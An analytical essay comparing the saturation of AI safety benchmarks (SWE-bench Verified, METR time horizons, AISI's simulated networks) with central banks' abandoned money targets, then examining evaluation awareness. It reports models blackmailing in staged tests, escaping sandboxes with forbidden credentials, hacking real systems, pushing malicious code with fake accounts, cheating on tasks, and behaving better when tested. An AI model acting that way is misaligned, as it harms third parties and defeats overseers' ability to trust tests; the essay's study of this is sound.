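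The starting score was low partly because the makers tried each question on the leading models of the time and kept those that the models got wrong. A new model that was no better overall, but made different mistakes, would have scored higher. Central banks had the reverse problem when they picked the monetary aggregate with the best record and it then did worse.

The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. Scores on the original exam rose by about three percentage points a month. At that pace, scores on the new version would reach 100% in less than a year, though progress usually slows on the last questions. The exam measures general knowledge and reasoning rather than any particular danger, so its saturation matters mostly to people tracking how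 fast AI is improving.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source projects. For each task, the model gets a description of the problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Automatic tests hidden from the model then check whether the change works.

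SWE-bench was a safety metric as well as a coding test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's safety policy. An earlier version of the test contained tasks that nobody could fairly pass, so OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500.

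In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tried to find out whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

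In 49 of these, the checks required details that didn't matter. One task required a function with a particular name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the checks tested for features that the description had left out. The remaining seven had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, all of which o3 had found hard. But 82 tasks are 16.4% of the test's 500. If nobody could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

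Some models had passed faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. One of them required an option that the task description didn't name, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 rounds. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the programmer's original fix or the exact wording of the problem, and Gemini could do so from the task's ID number alone.

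OpenAI gives examples of this but doesn't say how many cases there are, so nobody can subtract the effect from a model's score. The Bank of Canada had the same difficulty when it wanted to lower its M1 target range but didn't know how much money had left M1.

Faulty tasks are worse than contamination for a safety decision because they make a model look less able than it is. If a safety policy had called for stronger safeguards at a score of 85%, a model that could do every fair task and had memorised nothing would never have triggered them. Contamination makes a model look more able than it is, so an overseer may add safeguards that the model didn't need.

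OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, on which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It also wants more tests that experts write privately and people grade by hand, which costs more. The research group Epoch AI still publishes results for the old test but labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a measure with no maximum score, called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon may take only a few minutes to finish a one-hour task.

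METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and *k* is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. If *h* is one hour and *k* is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

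METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, can still saturate, because METR needs tasks that the model fails. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, its time horizon is beyond the longest of them, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the margin of error extended up to 21 hours.

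In January 2026 METR enlarged its test set from 170 to 228 tasks and fixed or removed tasks that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had done only five of those 31, and METR estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an upper limit of about 12 hours.

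Other estimates moved further, although the models had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because estimates rose for recent models and fell for old ones, progress looked faster. Since 2023 the horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks (about 4.6-fold growth a year) and every 131 days on the new ones (about 6.9-fold). METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new set better and accepts that the tasks measure something slightly different. The Federal Reserve accepted a similar change in what it measured, in return for better measures, when it redefined its monetary aggregates in 1980.

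Two months later METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to its statistical methods. Correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for the models. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's human timings and found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons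 themselves changed more, rising by 28 to 47% when the analysis included people who tried a task and failed, whom METR had left out. So the trend is better evidence than any one model's horizon, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know that model's horizon.

In November 2026 METR published results on longer and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The rest of the title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

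On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, so human results no longer provide a higher standard to measure models against. Long tasks are also expensive to time. If two people each do 50 tasks that take 32 hours apiece, METR has to pay for 3,200 hours of expert work. The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks with answers that a computer can check, which excludes much of researchers' work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added open-ended tasks, such as designing a new AI test and scoring philosophical arguments. People have to judge the results, and two judges may disagree.

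### The simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can take over simulated company networks. The first of these tests, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the test. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Because AISI counted steps, it could see models improving before any finished.

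AISI warned at the time that networks without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview also beat AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", in May. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, "Zero Energy", follows many standard security practices and has no deliberately planted way in.

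| Network | Model | Reported | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

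Zero Energy took five months to build. After the results came in, AISI's chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost still do. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168.

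A perfect score on this test also shows less than it seems to. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models ran with their safeguards switched off. The network had no staff defending it, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Another test is needed to find out whether these models could take over a network that people are actively defending.

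### What saturation does to a safety decision

Developers' safety policies name dangerous abilities and require stronger safeguards for any model that has them. Often nobody can test for the ability itself, because a real test would be illegal, dangerous or very slow. So developers use an easier task as a rule-out test. If a model can't do the easier task, it almost certainly can't do the dangerous one.

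Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would pass the easier test 95% of the time. While models are weak, only 5% of those without the ability pass. If the new model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 10% to 0.6%, and the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. A few years later, 90% of models without the ability pass as well. If the developer tests another model with the same 10% starting estimate and it passes, the chance rises only to 10.5%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. This model may be no more dangerous than the earlier one, but the developer no longer has a test result showing that it is probably safe.

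A failure can also mislead. Mythos Preview's failures on Cooling Tower in April did not prove that it lacked the ability, because AISI capped how much computing it could use on each attempt and it was still improving when it reached the cap. A model may also perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could seriously help someone with only a basic technical education make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could rule out this ability in its earlier models, but not in Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. In one trial, people drafted plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet.

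Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. These included tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block a narrow range of answers about weapons. The policy put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, so it still led to a clear decision after the test results had become ambiguous.

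Another threshold, for autonomy, was whether a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. The company tested this with automated coding and research tasks, including some of the harder ones from SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic wrote in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report a developer publishes with a new model) that the model had saturated most of these tests and that they no longer helped rule out this ability.

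It relied mainly on a staff survey instead. None of the 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better software built around it. Their estimates of how much the model had raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

The sixteen employees surveyed were probably right to answer no. They used the model every day, and it's easy to tell when a model can't be left alone with a week's work. But they worked for the same company on similar problems, so their answers weren't independent, and they had a stake in the model's release. The survey also becomes harder to interpret once a few people say yes, because someone then has to decide how many are too many.

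Anthropic also took precautions here, publishing a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Its policy would have required that report if the model had crossed the threshold.

That same month Anthropic rewrote the policy, saying it was much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either, and newer models might come out before a long laboratory trial ended. The new policy relies more on regular risk reports, in which Anthropic weighs all its evidence. Anthropic also dropped an earlier promise to stop training more powerful models if adequate safeguards weren't ready. The problems with the tests were real, but they don't explain this change, which Anthropic made partly because competitors might carry on regardless.

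### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has had two capability levels since April 2025. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The framework defines both levels in words, by the kinds of harm a model could make possible. Automated tests give a first indication of a model's level, and slower studies by experts follow. An internal group then reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders. OpenAI could therefore stop using SWE-bench Verified without rewriting either level, much as a central bank with an inflation target can stop using money growth as an indicator.

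In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology as a precaution, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe harm.

In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, and AISI considered that its Zero Energy results supported the rating. A saturated test can still support such a rating, because a model that takes over a hardened network in every run has shown a dangerous ability. But OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so a harder test could show that a later model is more dangerous without changing its rating. More therefore now depends on whether the safeguards work.

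### Judgement in place of a fixed threshold

A fixed score threshold works badly once models have passed it. If the developer leaves it unchanged, every later model triggers the same safeguards, whatever else the evidence shows. If the developer raises it, they still have to judge by how much. People who weigh all the evidence can also use information that no test captures, such as what a model's daily users say about its weaknesses. Central banks similarly gave up money targets for forecasts built on many indicators.

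The main argument against it is that the developer judges its own product and loses money if it finds the product too dangerous to release. Svensson's answer for central banks was to publish the models, data and judgements behind a forecast so that outsiders could check them. AI developers have commercial reasons not to do this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using unusual access that the company had granted. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Readers therefore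 have to trust METR's weighing of evidence they can't see. That is still better than having to trust the developer alone, and METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence.

Benjamin Friedman's remark about straitjackets also applies here, because people who don't trust the overseer will want a fixed rule even if it is crude. But the rule doesn't have to be a test score. In May 2025 Anthropic used its judgement to decide that the evidence on Opus 4 was no longer reassuring, though its policy had already fixed what would follow. A developer under such a policy has less room to talk itself into a release than one that can judge both how dangerous the model is and what to do about it.

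The objection to such a rule is the burden it puts on developers. If tests can't rule out a dangerous ability in any new model, every new model needs the stronger safeguards. This was manageable for biological weapons, since the filters affect a small share of conversations. But the strongest safeguards may be out of reach. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need government help. A developer that can't provide the required safeguards has to stop if it follows the rule, and Anthropic was no longer willing to promise that.

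## Alignment tests that models recognise as tests

Alignment tests measure what a model does when it has a chance to do something its developer wouldn't want, whereas capability tests measure what it can do when it tries. Testers stage a situation, run the model through it many times and count how often it misbehaves. In *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), for example, models handled the email of a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down, and the researchers counted how often the model tried to blackmail him.

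The count helps with a release decision only if conduct in the test predicts conduct in use. It won't if real users never put the model in a situation like the staged one, or if the model recognises the staging and acts differently because of it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. A model can act differently in tests without planning to deceive anyone. If training has rewarded careful conduct in situations that look like tests, the model may be more careful there than elsewhere. This is a version of the Lucas critique, since a rate measured under one set of beliefs may not hold under another.

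### How researchers measure recognition

The easiest way to measure how often a model recognises tests is to count the runs in which it says unprompted that it may be in one. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported such remarks in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, in which another model plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The count is too low if the model sometimes recognises a test without saying so. A developer could also lower the count by training the model not to mention tests, even though it would still recognise them.

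Researchers can also ask the model directly. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. For a randomly chosen test and real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study and 50% for guessing. But the question itself suggests the idea of a test to the model. The answer shows what the model can tell when it looks for signs of a test, which may not be what affected its conduct earlier.

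The third method is to read the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Researchers identify patterns that appear when a model treats a situation as a test, and can then look for them in runs where the model's text doesn't mention being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made.

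Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how recognition changed the model's behaviour. A model that notices a test gets the same score whether it then becomes more careful or takes more risks.

### Whether recognition changes conduct

Lynch and colleagues ran a version of the blackmail test in which the model first had to consider whether the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. The model itself sorted the runs into these groups, so recognising the test may not have caused the better conduct. Perhaps the model reasoned more carefully in some runs, and the extra care led it both to notice the staging and to reject blackmail.

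To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary the recognition and keep everything else the same. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues did something close to this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's model o3 to follow written principles against acting covertly, and its rate of covert acts in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested. Covert acts became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, so at least some of the improvement probably came from the models recognising the tests.

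Anthropic tried a more direct method on Sonnet 4.5, weakening the internal patterns linked to recognising tests, and bad conduct increased in some of the tests. But weakening a pattern may also damage something else the model needs. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, checked the method on a model whose behaviour in deployment they already knew, because they had trained it to write code in one style in tests and another in deployment. After they altered its internal activity, it used the deployment style even when the prompt indicated a test. This is encouraging, but a difference that researchers have planted may be easier to remove than one that arises by itself.

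### Claude Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandboxes

AI agents often work in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test Siren, which gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness. Something outside the sandbox would help with the task. For instance, an agent might have to repair a failed backup, and an administrator's password that would help is in a file it isn't supposed to reach. Nobody tells the model to leave the sandbox or gives it permission to. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first, so an escape does no harm.

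*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results Anthropic published with the model. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

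Two weeks later Anthropic published separate figures from Siren, which covers more than 1,700 scenarios. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that models used something outside the sandbox without reasonable authority at rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These rates differ from those in the November release, but in both sets the rate fell by more than 90% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2.

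The model may have become better behaved, or better at recognising tests, or both. Some arithmetic shows how much recognition would be needed to explain the fall on its own. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never misuses anything when it recognises a test. Then

misuse rate in the test = (1 − share of scenarios recognised) × misuse rate when it doesn't recognise the test

The rate in the test is 3.1%, so each possible share implies a different rate for the model when it sees no test.

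| Share of scenarios recognised | Implied misuse rate when it sees no test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

If the model recognised 43% of the scenarios as tests, its conduct had improved a great deal. If it recognised 92%, it might have behaved no better than Mythos 5 in the scenarios it took to be real. Above 92%, the test result is compatible with almost any conduct in those scenarios.

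The 43% and 96% figures were measured in other tests, and neither can simply be put into the formula. The 43% is the score from Anthropic's audits. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment test. That figure probably overstates how often recognition changed anything, because a model can consider the possibility of a test, reject it and carry on as before.

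A comparison between two other Claude models suggests that conduct really improved. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have almost the same recognition score in Anthropic's audits (35% and 36%), yet in Siren, Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources at least about eight times as often as any of the Claude 5.5 models. Recognition can't explain that difference unless Opus 5.5 is much better at recognising Siren in particular. The newer models also still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32% of scenarios. A model behaving well only to satisfy the examiners would presumably have stayed inside, though it might have guessed that they cared mainly about what it did afterwards.

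The evidence on the other side comes from outside Anthropic. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. In some runs, peralice added one line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the line made hardly any difference (57% without it and 53% with it).

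The experimenter decided which runs got the line, so this comparison avoids the sorting problem in the blackmail test. It may understate the effect. If Fable 5.2 recognised the test in half of the runs without the line, and cheated in 7% of those, it must have cheated in 61% of the others to average 34%, which would be no better than Fable 5.1.

peralice also tried an ordinary coding task that happened to have an exploitable flaw, and Fable 5.2 cheated on it. Overall it seemed to exploit weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5, although it cheated far less on tasks designed as bait. This is what one would expect from a model that has learned to recognise bait. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and tested the added line in a single environment chosen because the model cheated there. Cheating on a coding task also isn't the same as using someone else's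 password.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether models newer than Mythos 5 behave better because of their training or because they recognise the tests. Both explanations are probably partly right. Anthropic thinks that training the newer models to respect boundaries may have helped, but it hasn't fully established the cause.

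Anthropic could narrow the question by rerunning the Siren scenarios with the model's internal patterns for recognising tests weakened. If misuse stayed near 1%, better conduct would be the more likely explanation for the low rate. If it rose towards Mythos 5's 25.8%, test recognition would be more likely. It would also help to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. Suppose a model does so in only 10% of real tasks. At the rates in the table, it would misuse something in 35% of equally tempting real situations if it had recognised 92% of the test scenarios, and in 5% if it had recognised 43%. If it suspected a test everywhere, its test results would be a fairly good guide to its conduct in use, at least until it stopped being suspicious.

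### When a model treats real people as part of a test

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In July 2026 AISI found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, as it usually did then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code (AISI, 2026). AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

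In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A belief that nothing was real can therefore excuse only part of its conduct. The researchers recommend that testers count bad acts as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do the same damage as one that doesn't care whether it harms people.

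It also complicates the comparison between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If Mythos 5 took some of the sandbox scenarios for a game, its 39% may overstate how it would act in work it believed to be real. In its written guidance, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and says it is prudent to act as if the consequences may be real. A newer model that had learned to do this would show less misuse even in tests it recognised, and the improvement would carry over to real use.

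### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product designed to detect its own tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in the cars that detected the official emissions test from signs such as speed, steering wheel position and air pressure. The cars ran their emissions controls fully during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

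As with the AI models, the cars' good laboratory results were real but applied only in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving with measuring equipment on board. On most of their routes, two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit.

The comparison fails on intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch on purpose, so investigators could look for it in the code and hold people responsible. A developer can unintentionally produce a model that behaves differently in tests, and may not know it. Volkswagen's software also always made the results look better, whereas a model that identifies a possible test may behave worse, as Mythos 5 seems to have done.

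Measuring behaviour in real use is also harder for AI than for cars. A car's exhaust can be measured on any drive, but a serious bad act by an AI system may be very rare. To be 95% sure that such an act occurs no more than once in 100,000 tasks, a developer would need to examine about 300,000 tasks and find none. Somebody also has to recognise the act, whereas a sensor measures nitrogen oxides automatically.

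### Making tests more like real use

The obvious remedy is to make staged situations more convincing. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), tests need realistic data and realistic responses from the tools a model uses, because inconsistencies can give a test away. But better models will notice smaller inconsistencies. The temptation to misbehave is also a clue, since few real tasks include an administrator's password that the model can reach but is forbidden to use.

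Realistic tests are also harder to contain. AISI's July tests gave models access to the real internet, which led to an attempted attack on a stranger's software. AISI no longer connects models to it by default. This was the right decision, but a simulated internet gives models another way to recognise that they are being tested.

Testers can get around some of this by starting from records of real use. They take a task that a real person gave an earlier model, stop the record partway through and let the new model continue. The opening is authentic, but testers have to simulate how files and websites would respond to any action the earlier model never took. Serious temptations are also rare. If one real task in 100,000 contains one, a million records will contain about ten. The users whose work is in those records may also not want anyone to reuse it.

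With any of these methods, testers can run the same scenarios with and without a cue that points to a test, and publish both rates. A large gap is a clear warning, but a small one offers limited reassurance because the model may have recognised the test in both sets of runs. A cue in the prompt is also not quite the same as a model's own suspicion. It may remind the model to be careful, as a sign about cameras might deter a shoplifter who had never thought about them.

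### Published incidents as a check

Incidents show what models did when the consequences were real, so they can reveal problems that tests missed. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic tested it and found that it behaved better than most earlier Claude models, though sometimes recklessly. AISI's incident made the model look much worse, and the later sandbox results were consistent with that.

One company's disclosure can also lead another to check for similar incidents. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how this disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real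 organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in all four cases Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet.

In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating from very low to low because these incidents had made it less certain.

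Incident reports are hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four. But four in 481 million is weak evidence of how the models behave when they get an opportunity, because most of those transcripts probably offered none. A company that publishes more incidents than another may also be looking harder or being more honest. Reports can also come late. Anthropic's fourth case dated from January 2026 but was found only in August, because the first search had missed the set of transcripts that contained it. Incident reports are therefore better evidence that a reassuring test result was wrong than that it was right.

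### Keeping the model's reasoning out of training

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers read it for signs of bad intentions and for remarks about being tested. Some researchers, including Korbak, Balesni and colleagues in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), want developers to be careful about training that could make this reasoning less informative. The strict version of the proposal is that developers should not reward or penalise a model for what its visible reasoning contains. If they reward reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to produce it without changing its conduct, much as the corset improved the British government's £M3 figures without reducing credit much. Under the strict rule, the reasoning would remain an information variable, which developers read but don't try to steer. They would lose a convenient way to correct a model when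 they see it reasoning badly, and they might still influence the reasoning indirectly by training on the final answers. The rule also doesn't protect against other causes of decay. AISI reports that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so there may be less to read even if no developer trains on it.

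## What the cases have in common and where AI differs from money

The table compares four money targets that central banks gave up with four AI tests that have lost some of their value or may be losing it. The delay is the time between the first sign of decay and the overseer's first public admission of it. Some of the dates are matters of judgement.

| Indicator | Final goal | Main cause of decay | First sign | Delay before admission | Replacement |
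|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US M1 | Stable prices and growth | Cash management and new accounts | 1974: forecasts too high | 8 years | M2 |
| US M2 | Stable prices and growth | Mutual funds and thrift closures | Early 1990s: M2 falls short of forecasts | Up to 3 years | Many indicators |
| Canadian M1 | Stable prices | New bank accounts | 1981: M1 too weak for the level of spending | Over a year | None until the 1991 inflation target |
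| British £M3 | Stable prices and less government borrowing | End of lending limits, then competition among banks | Late 1971: M3 forecasts too low | 14 years | M0 and the exchange rate |
| SWE-bench Verified | Few serious harms | Faulty and leaked tasks | Late 2025: scores level off | About 6 months | SWE-bench Pro |
| METR's time horizon | Few serious harms | Models outgrow the tasks | Late 2025: very wide margins of error | A few months at most | Longer tasks, then open-ended ones |
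| AISI's simulated networks | Few serious harms | Models outgrow the networks | April 2026: a model completes the first one | None | Harder networks |
| Anthropic's sandbox tests | Few serious harms | Models may recognise the test | November 2026: more suspicion in the model's output | None | None yet |

The 14-year delay for £M3 is the most debatable figure, because the count starts before Britain had a target. In his October 1986 lecture *Financial change and broad money*, the Governor of the Bank of England said that the velocity of broad money had fallen by an average of 4% a year since 1980, after rising for most of the post-war period. Counting from 1980, the delay was about five years. He also called the record of setting and hitting targets "less than impressive". Britain had met only two of its last six annual targets for £M3, and it met one of those after raising the range.

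### Early signs and late admissions

People who made forecasts and compared them with the results usually saw the decay first. Goldfeld and the Federal Reserve's staff had found the M1 errors by 1976, and Hacche published the British errors two years before the first target. A central bank could make this check itself if it kept up its other analysis. Greenspan (1996) recalled that the Federal Reserve had kept up its other analysis, partly to check that money was still a reliable signal. But he also described M1 as a useful guide in the 1970s, which is generous given what Goldfeld found.

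SWE-bench Pro, the coding test that OpenAI recommended in February 2026, had early critics too. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the test was worse than the one it replaced. A commenter reported checking the whole set and finding 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter had told the test's maintainers and received no reply.

Noticing that a link may break is easier than knowing how it will break. The analysts who doubted P\* in 1989 correctly expected M2's velocity to change but got the direction wrong.

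Central banks often stopped using an indicator well before they said so. Canada ignored M1 for more than a year, and Britain cut interest rates in July 1980 with £M3 above its range, five years before it suspended the target. The American M1 target was an exception. Friedman and Kuttner estimated month by month how strongly the federal funds rate responded when M1 was off target. They found no sign of a response in the first two years. The response became clear only in early 1980 and faded in 1986, shortly before the target ended. The Federal Reserve therefore relied on M1 most heavily several years after the first evidence that the link was failing.

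In *The Rise and Fall of Money Growth Targets* (1996), Benjamin Friedman compared how much the Federal Reserve said it relied on money growth with how much it actually did. He concluded that any economic case for the targets had disappeared long before the 1990s, so the Federal Reserve was right to abandon them. He was less sure that it had been right to adopt them.

A central bank could also drop a target and keep monitoring the indicator. After Britain suspended the £M3 target in 1985, the Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* explained that the faster broad money grew, the more reassurance the authorities would want from other indicators. In his 1987 Budget speech (Hansard, 1987), Lawson gave up the broad money target but said he would still take broad money into account.

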